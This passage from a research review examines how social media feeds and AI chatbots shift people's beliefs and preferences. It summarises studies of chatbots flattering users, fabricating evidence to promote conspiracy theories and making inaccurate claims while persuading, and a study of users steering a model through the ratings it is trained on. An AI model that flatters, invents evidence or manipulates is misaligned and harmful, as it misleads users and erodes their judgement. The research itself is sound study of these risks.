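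The fourth row is easy to mistake for persuasion. Suppose half of a service's 100 users love watches, and 40 of the other 50 leave. The share who love watches rises from 50% to 83%, even though nobody's taste has changed. Krueger and colleagues included this kind of change in their news simulation and measured it separately from changes in readers' interests. Researchers who study a real feed need to follow both the people who leave and those who stay.

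Even when an idea makes users worth more to a feed, the feed may gain more by promoting a different idea. Suppose woodworking videos would also turn the user into someone who earns the feed 0.8 per session, but would bore her less at first, earning 0.5 in the first session. Over three sessions they would earn 2.1, compared with 1.9 for watch videos, so the feed does better to make her a woodworker. A feed of this kind favours ideas that lose it little engagement while users take them up and whose holders earn it a lot afterwards. An idea spreads further if its holders tell their friends, but the feed gains from this only if it brings in more engagement.

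A flattering chatbot may not favour any particular idea. If it agrees with both socialists and libertarians, both groups may become harder to convert, but neither gains an advantage over the other. An idea would gain more than its rivals if its holders rated agreement more generously than other users did, because training would then teach the chatbot to agree with them more readily.

Four conditions must hold for a system's training to help an idea spread because the idea changes preferences. The content that carries the idea must change what people want, and that change must raise the system's score enough to outweigh any early loss. The system must then show the content more often as a result, and the people it reaches must keep the idea or pass it on. The simulations support the first two conditions under the assumptions their designers built in, but none tracked a particular idea from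 one holder to the next.

A company could test more of the chain by training two copies of its recommender, one rewarded only for engagement in the current session and the other for later engagement as well. If the second copy showed much more content about watches to people who had no interest in them, the reward for later engagement would be the likely reason. The company would still have to ask those people whether their tastes had changed, since they might have come back because they liked the presenter. It would also have to find out whether they had interested anyone else in watches.

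Holders may also be able to help an idea spread without being more engaged than other users. *LLM Hypnosis* (2025) shows that people who can only rate a chatbot's replies can change what it later tells all its users, if the developer trains on those ratings. If a creed taught its members to give a thumbs-up whenever a chatbot repeated the creed's teachings, those teachings could then reach people who had never met a member.

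## Field experiments on recommendation feeds

Most experiments on real users randomly assign some to a recommendation feed, usually called an algorithmic feed, and others to a chronological feed, which shows the newest posts from accounts they follow. Audits, a weaker method, record what each feed would show the same person. This reveals what the algorithm promotes but not how it affects that person over time.

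Nearly all of this research is about politics. Its most common measure is affective polarisation, or how much more warmly people feel towards their own party than towards the other. Disliking a party is closer to a preference than to a belief, but it is a poor guide to how people want to spend their time or money.

### Switching the algorithm off

Around the 2020 US election, Meta worked with outside academics on experiments on Facebook and Instagram. In *How do social media feed algorithms affect attitudes and behavior* (2023), Guess, Malhotra and colleagues gave a random group of consenting users a chronological feed from 24 September to 23 December. These users spent much less time on the platforms. *A Primer on the Meta 2020 US Election Research Studies* (Iyer, 2023) reports that the change also raised the share of Facebook content from untrustworthy sources by more than two thirds and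 cut uncivil content by almost half. But Guess, Malhotra and colleagues found no significant effect on polarisation, knowledge of the election or turnout.

Other experiments in the project reduced particular kinds of content. *Like-minded sources on Facebook are prevalent but not polarizing* reports that, in an experiment with 23,377 users, cutting posts from politically like-minded sources by about a third had no detectable effect on eight measures of attitudes and beliefs. In *The Effects of Political Advertising on Facebook and Instagram*, removing political adverts for six weeks made no detectable difference to polarisation, turnout or opinions of the candidates.

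Bergeron-Boutin, Nyhan and colleagues (2026), in *Untrustworthy Sources on Facebook and Instagram in 2020*, tested removing posts from sources that had repeatedly published falsehoods. The posts were removed for half of nearly 16,000 users over three months, which cut those users' exposure to such sources by about 70%, according to UTS's *Meta-backed research finds exposure to untrustworthy social media is rare* (2026). None of the ten outcomes measured on each platform changed, including belief in false claims. But the removal affected only about three of the 250 posts a Facebook user saw each day. Only a small minority of users saw political content dominated by untrustworthy sources, and the estimates for the heaviest consumers were too imprecise to rule out a modest effect.

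Meta also changed its ordinary feed during the study. Bagchi, Menczer and colleagues pointed out in *Social media algorithms can curb misinformation, but do they?* (2024) that the company had made 63 emergency changes to limit false claims of voter fraud, and that the 2023 paper did not report them. They estimated that the share of news views going to untrustworthy sources fell by about 24%. Guess and colleagues had found 40.9% less untrustworthy content in the algorithmic feed than in the chronological one. Setting the chronological feed's share at 100 puts the algorithmic feed's at about 59, or about 78 without the 24% cut. The emergency changes could therefore explain nearly half the difference. The true figure may be lower, because the changes covered only part of the study and the two teams defined untrustworthy sources differently.

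According to a press report reposted on Slashdot, *Science Editors Raise New Doubts on Meta's Claims It Isn't Polarizing*, the journal *Science* ran an editorial alerting readers to the concerns about the study it had published. Meta replied that it had been open with the researchers about its actions. The dispute is mainly about what people saw, but it also affects the finding about attitudes. Meta's usual feed might have polarised people more than the cleaned-up one did, in which case leaving the usual feed might have reduced polarisation more.

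Even if Meta had changed nothing, the experiment would still be limited because the participants were already used to the algorithmic feed. It shows what happens when people leave that feed, not when they start using it.

### Switching it on

*The political effects of X's feed algorithm* (Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues, 2026) tested both. In the summer of 2023 the researchers recruited active American users of X, formerly Twitter, and paid them to stay on a randomly assigned feed for about seven weeks. Of the 4,965 who finished, about 1,200 had previously used the chronological feed and 3,760 the algorithmic one, which was the default. The researchers worked without X's help, so they mostly had to rely on participants' own reports of which feed they used. About 85% said they had kept to the assigned feed most or all of the time.

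The table shows the difference between people who switched and people who started on the same feed and stayed there, in percentage points.

| Outcome | Algorithm switched on | Algorithm switched off |
|---|---|---|
| Used X at least as much as before | +5.2 | −1.6 |
| Shared Republican policy priorities | +4.7 | +0.9 |
| Considered the investigations into Trump unacceptable | +5.5 | −1.0 |
| Lacked a positive view of Ukraine's president | +7.4 | −0.8 |
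| Followed conservative accounts | +3.7 | +0.2 |

All the differences in the first column and none in the second are statistically significant. On an index of all the questions about policy and current events, switching the algorithm on moved people 0.12 standard deviations in a conservative direction. A shift of that size would make someone in the middle of the group more conservative than about 55% of it. Republicans and independents seem to have accounted for most of the change. Neither switch significantly affected polarisation or which party people identified with.

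Conservative posts made up 17.1% of the algorithmic feed, compared with 14.6% of the chronological one. The algorithm had a larger effect on whose posts appeared, raising political activists' share from about 22% to 27% and cutting that of news organisations from 27% to 11%. The conservative tilt may predate Elon Musk's ownership of the platform. *Algorithmic Amplification of Politics on Twitter* (2021) used a group of nearly two million accounts that Twitter had kept on a chronological feed, and found that the algorithm favoured the mainstream right over the mainstream left in six of seven countries. The study measured how far posts travelled, not what readers thought of them.

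Gauthier and colleagues explain the difference between switching the algorithm on and switching it off by whom people followed. Users new to the algorithm began following conservative activists it had shown them. Those activists' posts would also appear in a chronological feed, so switching back would not remove them. The chronological feeds of people who had switched the algorithm on contained 60% more posts from conservative accounts than those of people who had never switched. If most long-standing users of the algorithm had already built up such lists of accounts, switching it off would have changed their feeds less than it otherwise would. The same could be true of the people in Meta's experiments.

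Another possible explanation is that people who had chosen a chronological feed differ from those who accepted the default. They may, for instance, care more about control over what they read, and may also react differently to new content. The results held up after the researchers adjusted for age, education and similar characteristics, but they could not adjust for personality. The 60% figure also comes from a small sample, because only 599 participants let the researchers record their feeds at the end, and most participants had not started on the chronological feed.

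No participant switched the algorithm on and then off again, so the study does not directly show that the new opinions last. A follow-up could move users from the chronological feed to the algorithmic one for seven weeks, then back for another seven. With participants' consent, the researchers could also remove the newly followed accounts for a random half of them. If the new opinions faded only in that half, this would show that the accounts had sustained them.

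### How a follow secures a future audience

Lasting changes in whom people follow would give some content an advantage that continues after the ranking that promoted it ends. Suppose a woman sees 100 posts a day on a chronological feed, 15 of them from conservative accounts. After a few weeks with the algorithm, she returns to the old feed and finds 24, the increase Gauthier and colleagues estimated. If nothing else changes, she will see about 3,300 more such posts over the next year, even though the algorithm no longer recommends them. An equally popular post that led nobody to follow its author would lose its audience as soon as the ranking changed.

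A follower is like the podcast listener who pays for a subscription, except that she gives attention instead of money. Selection on such a feed favours posts that win followers as well as posts that win clicks. Followers can also bring in new readers by reposting, but the next message can reach even those who never repost.

A conservative who follows an activist may have changed what she wants, or she may have discovered someone she would always have enjoyed, so the follow alone can't show which happened. Researchers could test this by asking people to rate some of the activist's posts before the experiment and similar posts afterwards. If the algorithm only introduced people to accounts that suited their existing tastes, the ratings should stay the same. If it changed their tastes, the ratings should rise as people see more of the posts, and the people whose ratings rose most should be the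 most likely to keep following the activist.

### Moving hostile posts up and down

In *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes*, Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues (2024) changed how prominently X showed one kind of post, without replacing the whole algorithm. They used a browser extension and a language model to find political posts that expressed at least four of eight hostile or undemocratic attitudes, such as support for partisan violence. In the summer of 2024, participants used X as usual for three days and then with altered feeds for seven.

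For one group, the extension moved these posts so far down the feed that people saw 91% fewer of them. By the end, on a 0-to-100 scale, they felt 2.1 degrees warmer towards the other party than a comparison group did. Another group saw 23% more such posts and ended up 2.5 degrees colder. The plausible range for each figure runs from almost nothing to more than four degrees. Most of the 1,256 people who finished reported noticing no effect on their experience of X, so few can have been giving the answers they thought the researchers wanted.

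In surveys placed in the feed, people also reported feeling about five points less angry when they saw fewer of these posts and about five points angrier when they saw more. These differences did not appear when people described their emotions over the whole week. Nobody measured whether the change in their feelings about the other party also faded later, since the final survey took place the day after the experiment ended.

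*The Prosocial Ranking Challenge* (Stray, Baker and colleagues, 2026) reports a much longer test on Facebook, Reddit and X, which ran from September 2024 to February 2025. The researchers randomly assigned 9,386 people to their usual feeds or to one of five alternatives, including one that favoured posts showing compassion and curiosity and another that added news from reliable outlets. On average, the five alternatives narrowed the gap between people's feelings towards their own party and the other by about 1.5 degrees. The effect on the main index of polarisation was only 0.03 standard deviations.

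Six months of treatment did not have a much larger effect than one week. Perhaps the feed moves people's feelings to a new level and keeps them there, instead of adding a little more every week. But the two teams changed different content, and Stray and colleagues could not alter what people saw on their phones, so the comparison does not settle this. A better test would continue the same treatment for six months, survey people every few weeks, then restore their original feeds and keep surveying them.

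The alternatives had only small effects on use. People spent about 20 seconds less per day on Facebook and 20 seconds more on X. Based on these results, a company could reduce hostility a little without losing many users, although people reported slightly worse experiences on the platforms.

### What people click and what they say they want

A feed may serve people's impulses better than their considered wishes, even if it does not change what they want. In *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media*, Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2023) examined this with 806 Twitter users in February 2023. They mixed the top ten tweets from each person's algorithmic and chronological feeds and asked the person about each tweet.

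The tweets chosen by the algorithm were more partisan and more hostile to the other side than those in the chronological feed, each by about a quarter of a standard deviation, and they expressed more anger. Readers said the algorithm's tweets made them feel worse about the other party. When asked whether they wanted to see more tweets like these, readers slightly preferred the algorithm's choices overall, by 0.06 standard deviations, but for political tweets they preferred the chronological feed, by 0.18.

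Milli and colleagues then built a third feed from the tweets people said they wanted. It contained less anger and hostility, mostly because it left out attacks on the reader's own side. Attacks on the other side were about as common as before. A feed based on what people say they want may therefore still be one-sided. Their answers may also reflect tastes that years of using Twitter helped form, which a single survey cannot detect.

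On YouTube, users' own choices seem to explain much of what they watch. Homa Hosseinmardi and colleagues (2024) studied this with "counterfactual bots", automated accounts that first watched the same videos as a real user. Some bots then kept copying that user, while others followed only YouTube's recommendations. On average, the second group watched less partisan content, and the difference was largest for bots that had copied heavy viewers of partisan videos. When a bot with a partisan history switched to moderate videos, the recommendations beside each video lost their partisan slant after about 30 videos.

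This is good evidence against the idea that YouTube was steadily pushing people towards extremes at the time of the study. Milli and colleagues cite other research in which users often reached extreme channels through subscriptions and links from outside the site. But bots have no tastes that a feed could change. If recommendations had years earlier encouraged a real viewer to develop partisan tastes, her later choices would look like her own, and the bot that copied her would look more partisan than the current recommendations. A subscription can also reflect an old recommendation, as can a follow on X.

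### Learning to express outrage

Feeds can also affect people by changing the responses their posts get. William Brady and colleagues (2021) studied 12.7 million tweets by 7,331 Twitter users. People who received more likes and shares than usual for expressing moral outrage were more likely to express it again. Two experiments with 240 participants in total also found that rewarding outrage encouraged it. Feedback made less difference in ideologically extreme networks, where outrage was already common, probably because people could see what others expected of them.

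Someone may express outrage only because it earns him likes, or he may come to value it for its own sake. A researcher could test this by hiding the number of likes for a month. If he kept posting angrily, it would be more likely that he had formed a lasting habit or a new concern, and asking what he cared about could help separate the two.

A more recent experiment found no such change in behaviour. Northwestern University's *Researchers found that 'diversifying' social feeds cut exposure to toxic content* (2026) reports that Brady's team assigned 2,000 American users of Bluesky to one of three feeds for eight weeks around the 2024 election. An engagement-based feed showed its users about 37% more outrage and political content than a chronological feed before the election and nearly 80% more afterwards. These users thought their networks were more hostile to the other party, and they underestimated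 how inappropriate other people considered toxic posts. However, their posting, liking and sharing did not differ significantly.

The two studies are compatible because they changed different parts of the process. A new feed changes what its user reads, but likes on her own posts depend on what other people see. The Bluesky experiment had only 2,000 participants on a large platform, so most of a participant's readers would still have been using other feeds. If everyone's feed promoted outrage, her angry posts would probably reach more readers and earn more likes, and she could learn to write more of them. The experiment was not designed to create that feedback.

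### Posts written with AI

Field evidence on AI-generated posts still mostly measures how many reactions they get. In *AI writing on social media is associated with greater engagement and productivity*, Wu, Ng and colleagues (2026) used software to estimate, on a scale from 0 to 1, how heavily AI had edited each of 995,629 LinkedIn posts from June 2025 to February 2026. They compared posts by the same author, so the results do not simply reflect popular authors using more AI. Each 0.1 increase in the score was associated with 1.5% more engagement. If that pattern held across the whole scale, a post scoring 1 would get about 16% more engagement than one scoring 0.

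AI-assisted posts were also more likely to include requests to readers. For each 0.1 increase in the score, a request to follow the author became 5% more likely and a request to comment 3% more likely. Posts with a request for comments received about 60% more comments than the same author's other posts. This result resembles the one for Facebook posts, which spread better with a request to copy them, but authors may also have requested comments mainly when they expected a discussion. The requests explained only about 5% of the link between AI and engagement, and the posts' greater length explained most of it.

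Authors whose use of AI rose during the study began posting about 11% more often, while those whose use barely changed posted 6% less often. More posts and more engagement per post would give AI-assisted writing a growing share of attention. But authors chose when to use AI, and perhaps saved it for announcements they cared about. Readers were also not asked whether the posts had changed their minds.

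No randomised test of AI-written feeds seems to exist yet. Researchers could randomly assign people to feeds written by humans, by AI, or by both, with the same mix of topics and political views and posts of similar length. After returning people to their usual feeds, they could track their opinions and which accounts they followed for several months. If only the AI-written posts led to lasting follows, they could then test whether requests to follow caused this.

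### Why the results differ

The studies are easier to reconcile once the changes they made are compared. The table covers their results on hostility between the parties only.

| Study | Change to the feed | Time on the changed feed | Effect on hostility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guess and colleagues | Algorithm switched off | Three months | None detected |
| Gauthier and colleagues | Algorithm switched on or off | Seven weeks | None detected |
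| Piccardi and colleagues | Far fewer hostile political posts | Seven days | Slightly less |
| Piccardi and colleagues | More hostile political posts | Seven days | Slightly more |
| Stray and colleagues | Five alternatives, mostly favouring constructive posts | Up to six months | Slightly less |

Switching between algorithmic and chronological order changes many things at once, and some of the effects may cancel out. On Facebook, the chronological feed contained less uncivil content but more political content and more content from untrustworthy sources. Piccardi and colleagues chose posts for their hostility, so their smaller change to the feed could have a clearer effect on people's feelings about the other party.

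The results also depend on which outcome a study measures, because changing what someone believes about a subject is probably easier than changing whom they like. Many Americans have held the same party loyalty for decades, but in 2023 they were still forming opinions about the investigations into Trump. A feed could therefore affect those opinions without changing which party people preferred. *Social media algorithms shape the beliefs people form* (Max Planck Institute for Human Development, 2026) describes a controlled experiment with about 1,500 people in which simple changes to the selection and ranking of posts altered beliefs.

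A null result from a few hundred people on each feed would also reveal little about small effects. One referee of Brady's *Redesigning algorithms to intervene on social norm misperceptions during a national election* noted that an earlier field study of 17,635 people had found effects on polarisation of only 0.03 to 0.06 standard deviations, which the referee considered large for this kind of research. Stray and colleagues' effect was at the bottom of that range.

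Three months may also be too short. *Evaluating for the long term* (2026) reviews experiments inside technology companies, including one in which the music service Pandora changed how many adverts listeners heard. Effects after a year could be more than twice as large as after two months. Adverts differ from politics, and the studies of political feeds have not run long enough to show whether their effects would also grow. Those studies also generally stopped measuring people at about the time the feeds returned to normal.

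Finally, changing the feeds of a few thousand people leaves the rest of the platform unchanged. As Iyer explains, people on Meta's chronological feed still saw posts from friends whose feeds used the algorithm. Milli and colleagues add that when authors learn to write posts that the algorithm ranks highly, those posts appear in chronological feeds too. Comparing the two feeds would miss this effect, which reaches both groups.

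*Counterfactual assessment of social media interventions by separating exposure from engagement* (2026) uses a model to estimate what would happen if everyone changed feeds. In the model, a chronological feed makes political debate less segregated, because users spread their attention more evenly across the leaders they already repost. Experiments on individuals' attitudes could miss this change. But the model keeps the connections between users and leaders fixed, so it cannot show how a new feed would affect whom people follow, and the X experiment suggests that this effect is important.

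A platform could measure these wider effects by randomising whole communities instead of individuals. It could choose towns whose residents mostly follow one another, then give everyone in some of them a new ranking and keep the old one in the rest. Authors would then write for an audience with the same ranking, and outraged posts would earn more or fewer likes throughout the town. After a year, the platform could restore the old ranking and see which opinions, habits and followed accounts remained. Such a test would need hundreds of towns, because each town would count as roughly one observation, however many people lived there.

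## Experiments on conversations with AI assistants

Unlike a feed, a chatbot can answer a person who disagrees with it. Researchers can also ask people what they think just before and just after the conversation. Most of these experiments measure beliefs, some measure how people judge themselves and others, and a few measure what people want. The results differ in how long the change lasts and in whether it is a change of preference at all. Hardly any of the experiments check whether people who have changed pass anything on to others.

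### Arguing against conspiracy theories, and for them

People who believe in a conspiracy theory are often hard to argue with, because the theory gives them reason to suspect its critics of being in on the plot. Costello, Pennycook and Rand nevertheless changed many believers' minds in *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI* (2024). About 2,200 Americans described a theory they believed and the evidence that convinced them. OpenAI's GPT-4 Turbo then argued against that evidence in a short written conversation. Belief fell by about 20% on average, and the drop was just as large two months later.

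So people can still give up an idea that has closed their minds. Distrusting critics in general doesn't give a believer an answer to a specific point, such as how hot steel must get before it weakens. But she has to agree to the conversation first, and these people had signed up for a study. Costello, Rabb and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing belief in conspiracy theories as they unfold using large language models*, applied the approach to theories about events that were still developing.

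The same method can also instil belief in conspiracy theories. Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026), in *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, had 3,996 Americans discuss a theory they were unsure about with a model that argued either for or against it. The ordinary version of GPT-4o raised belief by about 12 points on a 100-point scale when it argued for the theory and lowered it by about 13 when it argued against. One participant went from 49% to 99% confident that the government sprays "chemtrails" to control behaviour after a conversation in which the model invented evidence.

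A second conversation, in which the model corrected its false claims, lowered that participant's belief to 10%. In the first of the four experiments, correction lowered belief by 19 points on average, which left people more sceptical than when they started. By the test of the man who fasts because he fears hell, this was a change of belief, not preference. But the correction came within minutes, and someone who had spent a year among fellow believers might have formed friendships and loyalties that corrections would not change.

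Developers can limit the harm. When the researchers told GPT-4o to use only accurate claims, its arguments for a theory raised belief by less than 5 points, while its arguments against a theory worked about as well as before. Among newer models, Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3 Pro and Grok 4 all raised belief by 16 to 23 points on request. GPT-5.2 mostly argued against the theory even when instructed to promote it, and belief fell by 14 points.

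### What makes a chatbot persuasive

The largest persuasion trials cover ordinary politics. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) tested how well 19 models could persuade 76,977 British adults across 707 issues. People rated their agreement with a policy statement, talked with a model for about nine minutes, and rated it again. The average persuasive conversation moved opinion 9.4 points on a 100-point scale relative to a control group. Conversations with GPT-4o were 41% more persuasive than a 200-word message it had written.

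A month later, between 36% and 42% of GPT-4o's effect remained, so a shift of ten points would have shrunk to about four. This effect faded more than the one in the 2024 conspiracy trial. Perhaps people hear more about current policies in a month than about the moon landing, and some of what they hear moves them back toward their earlier views.

The table shows how much various changes added to a model's persuasive effect.

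| Change | Added effect, in points |
|---|---|
| Ten times as much computing power in the model's initial training | 1.6 |
| A newer version of GPT-4o, probably of the same size | 3.5 |
| Choosing each reply by its predicted effect, in open models | 2.3 |
| The same method in commercial models | 0.6 |
| Instructions to use facts and evidence | 2.3 |
| Information about the person | 0.4 |

The researchers trained a scoring model on 56,283 earlier conversations to predict how persuasive a reply would be. At each turn, the chatbot wrote at least 12 possible replies, and the person saw only the highest-scoring one. This process selects among versions of an argument before anyone hears them. It made a small open model about as persuasive as a much larger commercial one. The score did not account for whether the listener would repeat a reply to anyone.

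The most persuasive methods tended to produce more checkable claims, and each extra claim was associated with about 0.3 points more persuasion. The claims also became less accurate. Overall, 81% were accurate, but for the newer GPT-4o the share fell from 78% to 62% when it was instructed to use facts and evidence. In the most persuasive combinations of model, training and instructions, about 30% of claims were inaccurate. Inaccuracy doesn't seem to have increased persuasion, since telling one model to make things up did not make it more persuasive. Accuracy may have fallen because a model that has to supply 20 claims in nine minutes runs out of good ones.

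An opinion about a policy depends on both beliefs and values. A woman may come to support a new railway because she now cares more about public transport, or because she has heard that it will cost less than she thought. The importance of factual claims suggests that most of these people changed their opinions because their beliefs changed, not their values. Telling the model to appeal to moral values made it less persuasive than telling it to be as persuasive as possible.

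*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026) found that AI is now more persuasive than skilled human persuaders in written conversation. The 2024 model by Enquist and colleagues left open how much better than average a persuader can be, and the best persuader in text chat may now be an AI.

### Hearing that you were right

In *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) measured how often 11 AI models take the user's side. They used 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a quarrel and ask whether they behaved badly. The forum's readers had decided that all of these posters were in the wrong, but on average the models sided with the poster in 51% of cases.

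The researchers then asked 800 people to recall a real quarrel and discuss it with a chatbot that either approved or disapproved of what they had done. On seven-point scales, people who talked to the approving chatbot rated themselves about one point more in the right and half a point less willing to apologise or otherwise repair the relationship. In letters to the other person, 50% of those who had received approval apologised or admitted fault, compared with 75% of those who had received disapproval.

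These comparisons lack a neutral chatbot because people tended to take neutral replies as approval. Some of the difference may therefore come from critical chatbots making people contrite rather than from flattering ones making them stubborn. No one checked whether the quarrels ended differently. Willingness to apologise is closer to a preference than a view about chemtrails is, but here it probably followed from a belief. People who think they did nothing wrong have little reason to apologise, and the approving replies mentioned the other person's point of view less often.

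Flattery affects political opinions too. *Sycophantic AI increases attitude extremity and overconfidence* (Rathje, Ye and colleagues, 2025) reports three experiments with 3,285 people and four models. Participants first stated their position on a subject such as gun control and how certain they were of it (Tech Policy Press, *What Research Says About AI Sycophancy*). Talking with an agreeable chatbot made their views more extreme and more certain, while a disagreeable one had the opposite effect. The change in opinion came mainly from hearing facts on only one side, but PsyPost's *Sycophantic chatbots inflate people's perceptions that they are better than average* reports that people's enjoyment came from the validation. A developer could therefore, in principle, keep a chatbot friendly while having it present both sides.

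### How a taste for flattery could reach the next model

In the conversations about real quarrels, Cheng and colleagues found that people rated the approving chatbot's answers 9% higher for quality and were 13% more willing to return to it. Training on such ratings would make the next version more approving, as with OpenAI's withdrawn update, and users' ratings of that version could strengthen the tendency further.

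This cycle can run without changing anyone's preferences, since people liked being told they were right long before chatbots existed. Flattery would create its own demand only if people wanted more of it after receiving it for a while, and one conversation cannot show whether they do.

Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying*, followed 1,364 Americans for three weeks. A control group used no chatbot, and the other participants discussed a personal matter every other day with a sycophantic, neutral or challenging one. At the end, people with the sycophantic version still preferred to take their problems to friends and family, but this preference was 0.37 points weaker, on a seven-point scale, than among people with the neutral version. They were also slightly less satisfied with their social lives (5.51 compared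 with 5.70), although they spent as much time with other people.

A change in where people want to take their troubles looks like a change of preference. However, the shift appeared early and then stayed about the same size, so people may only have learned in the first week how easy the chatbot was to confide in, without any change in what they wanted. People did feel increasingly well understood by the chatbot over the three weeks, even though it kept no memory of earlier conversations. Their mood after talking to it did not improve in the same way.

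Unlike Rathje and colleagues, Ibrahim and colleagues found no sign that flattery made people rate themselves further above average. Their study used a neutral chatbot for comparison, covered less political subjects and lasted longer, and any of these could explain the difference.

In another of their experiments, 500 people tried all three chatbots without labels, and 54.6% chose to continue with the sycophantic one. These people were more likely to say they chose it because it understood them best and was easiest to talk to. People who chose the challenging chatbot more often said that its advice was the most objective. A company that let users pick a style would therefore provide a lot of flattery, even if its default model didn't flatter users.

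### Wanting and liking

Psychologists distinguish wanting something from liking it. The two usually go together, but a smoker can crave a cigarette that he will barely enjoy. In *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025) measured wanting and liking while people used a chatbot for a month.

The researchers studied "relationship-seeking" behaviour, in which a chatbot jokes, claims to have feelings, confides in the user and acts as though it cares about the friendship. They varied the strength of this behaviour with a steering vector, a pattern of numbers that they added to a model's internal activity or subtracted from it. They made five versions of Meta's Llama-3.1-70B, from cold and formal at −1 to extremely warm at +1. They estimated that the typical model released in 2025 stood at about 0.28 on this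 scale.

The trial randomly assigned 2,028 British adults to one of the versions and to conversations about either personal matters or politics. They talked with it for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks. The table compares the warm versions with the cold ones on 0-to-100 scales.

| What people reported | Average lead of the warm versions | Change in the lead over the month |
|---|---|---|
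| How engaging the chatbot was | 7.4 | Fell from 11 to 4 |
| How helpful it was | None detected | None detected |
| How well it seemed to understand them | 10.3 | Shrank |
| Sadness when conversations ended | 6.0 | Grew |
| Wish for AI companionship in future | 5.8, allowing for earlier answers | Asked only before and after |

This is the most direct test of a changed preference among these experiments. People came to want the warm chatbot more, even though they enjoyed it less as the weeks passed and found it no more helpful than the cold one. This helps rule out both an existing taste for pleasant company and a new belief that the chatbot was useful, so the want itself probably changed. Repetition also seems to matter, because in a parallel trial of 1,506 people who had only one conversation, the warm versions had no detectable effect on the wish for companionship a month later.

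The result has limits. Sadness at parting increased for every version, mostly in the last week, when people were about to lose the chatbot, so the increase may be an ordinary reaction to saying goodbye. People also liked the warm versions better than the cold ones right to the end, so "wanting without liking" here means that the two moved in opposite directions, not that anyone craved a chatbot they disliked. Because the trial scheduled the conversations, it could not show whether people would have come back more often on their own.

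Kirk and colleagues also looked at individual trends and found that 23% of participants came to want the chatbot more while liking it less. This is less alarming than it sounds, because wanting rose in about 68% of people and liking fell in about 41%, so about 28% would have shown both changes if the two trends were unrelated. Comparing the randomly assigned groups gives better evidence. For every 23 people who used a warm version instead of a cold one, about one more developed this pattern. Among those who also talked about personal matters, it was one more for every 11.

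Unexpectedly, attachment and the wish for future companionship peaked at a moderate warmth of about 0.5, and the warmest version put people off. Commercial models have been growing warmer each year, so they may be approaching the level with the largest effect.

It is harder to say whether this left users worse off. A month with a warm chatbot had no detectable effect on people's emotional or social health, judged by measures such as loneliness and depression that don't depend on how much they had come to want the chatbot. Results for dedicated companions are mixed. *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026) describes a six-week trial in which a wellness companion improved students' well-being compared with having no app, and another study in which texting a randomly chosen human peer relieved loneliness more than texting a chatbot did. *Living with AI Companions* (2026)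 reports that sustained use predicted less contact with people and, through that, lower well-being. This is weaker evidence than a trial, since people who are already withdrawing from their friends may turn to a companion.

Developers who relied on ratings from first conversations would favour the warm versions because of an 11-point lead that mostly disappears within a month. Ratings from later conversations would partly correct this. Return visits are closer to a measure of wanting, so a company that counted them might keep rewarding warmth after its users had tired of it.

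### Values that shift for a few minutes, and judgements that shift for weeks

Two trials published in 2026 tested whether people's values changed. In *Deflecting the Value Compass*, Rahman, Sadek and Desai (2026) gave 200 Americans real dilemmas in which personal interests conflicted with obligations to others. Participants discussed one dilemma with ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini, wrote advice for the person facing it, and filled in a standard questionnaire about their own values. The models had instructions not to recommend anything or advocate any value. A control group read a fixed text written by AI instead.

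After the conversations, people prioritized their own success and status more than before. On a six-point scale, the increase was more than half a point larger than in the control group. The three companies' models all shifted people's priorities in the same direction, so the effect would not cancel out across their users. The difference had almost disappeared by the end of the next task, which took about six minutes and involved no AI.

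A shift this brief cannot give anyone a lasting new value, but it could matter to someone who asks a chatbot about a job offer and replies to the employer straight afterwards. The conversations took about four minutes longer than reading the text, so Rahman and colleagues cannot tell whether the exchange or the extra time caused the change. People rated most things as slightly more important, with the largest increase for success, and did not come to care noticeably less about others.

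*Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values* (Teng, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) reports a longer-lasting effect from deliberate persuasion. In Hong Kong, 53 young adults used a nine-point scale to rate how immoral various acts were, such as a manager promoting a relative who does poor work. A chatbot then tried to lower high ratings and raise low ones. High ratings fell from about 7.5 to 7.0, and low ratings rose from 3.2 to 4.4. Two weeks later, they were 6.8 and 4.7.

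The chatbot always pushed towards the middle of the scale, where unusually high or low ratings tend to drift anyway when people answer a second time. Ratings did not change after neutral conversations, but those ratings had started near the middle, so they had little room to drift. Teng and colleagues report that further checks ruled out drift as the explanation. Even so, participants rated the same acts they had discussed, and their views on punishment did not change consistently. They may have accepted a good excuse for one manager without caring any less about fairness.

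### Whether people who change pass it on

None of these experiments followed an idea from a participant to somebody she knows.

| What changed | When researchers last found the change | Kind of change | Passing on to others |
|---|---|---|---|
| Belief in a conspiracy theory | After two months | Belief | Only intentions to post |
| Opinion on a policy | After a month, at about 40% of its first size | Mostly belief | Not measured |
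| Feeling in the right about a quarrel | Straight after the conversation | Belief | Not measured |
| Where to take personal problems | During three weeks of use | Possibly preference | Not measured |
| Wish for AI companionship | At the end of four weeks of use | Probably preference | Not measured |
| Priority of one's own success | Straight after the conversation | Preference, briefly | Not measured |
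| How immoral an act is | After two weeks | Moral judgement | Not measured |

The desire for AI companionship is the best candidate for a preference that helps a practice spread. People who want an AI companion may recommend one to a friend or pay for a subscription that funds its development. But Kirk and colleagues asked participants only whether they would seek AI companionship for themselves. Giving each participant a few invitation codes to share would have provided early evidence of whether they also recommend it to others.

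The conspiracy experiments come closest to measuring whether people pass an idea on, and they suggest that people who are persuaded of an idea don't necessarily spread it. In the last experiment by Costello and colleagues, participants wrote a social media post about their theory before and after the conversation and said whether they would share it. After a model argued against the theory, the share of people who would publish a post supporting it fell by 24 points. After a model argued for the theory, that share rose by at most 9 points, which could be due to chance, even with models that had changed beliefs a great deal. People may believe a doubtful story in private but not want to risk their reputation on it. For ethical reasons, the posts were an exercise that nobody else read.

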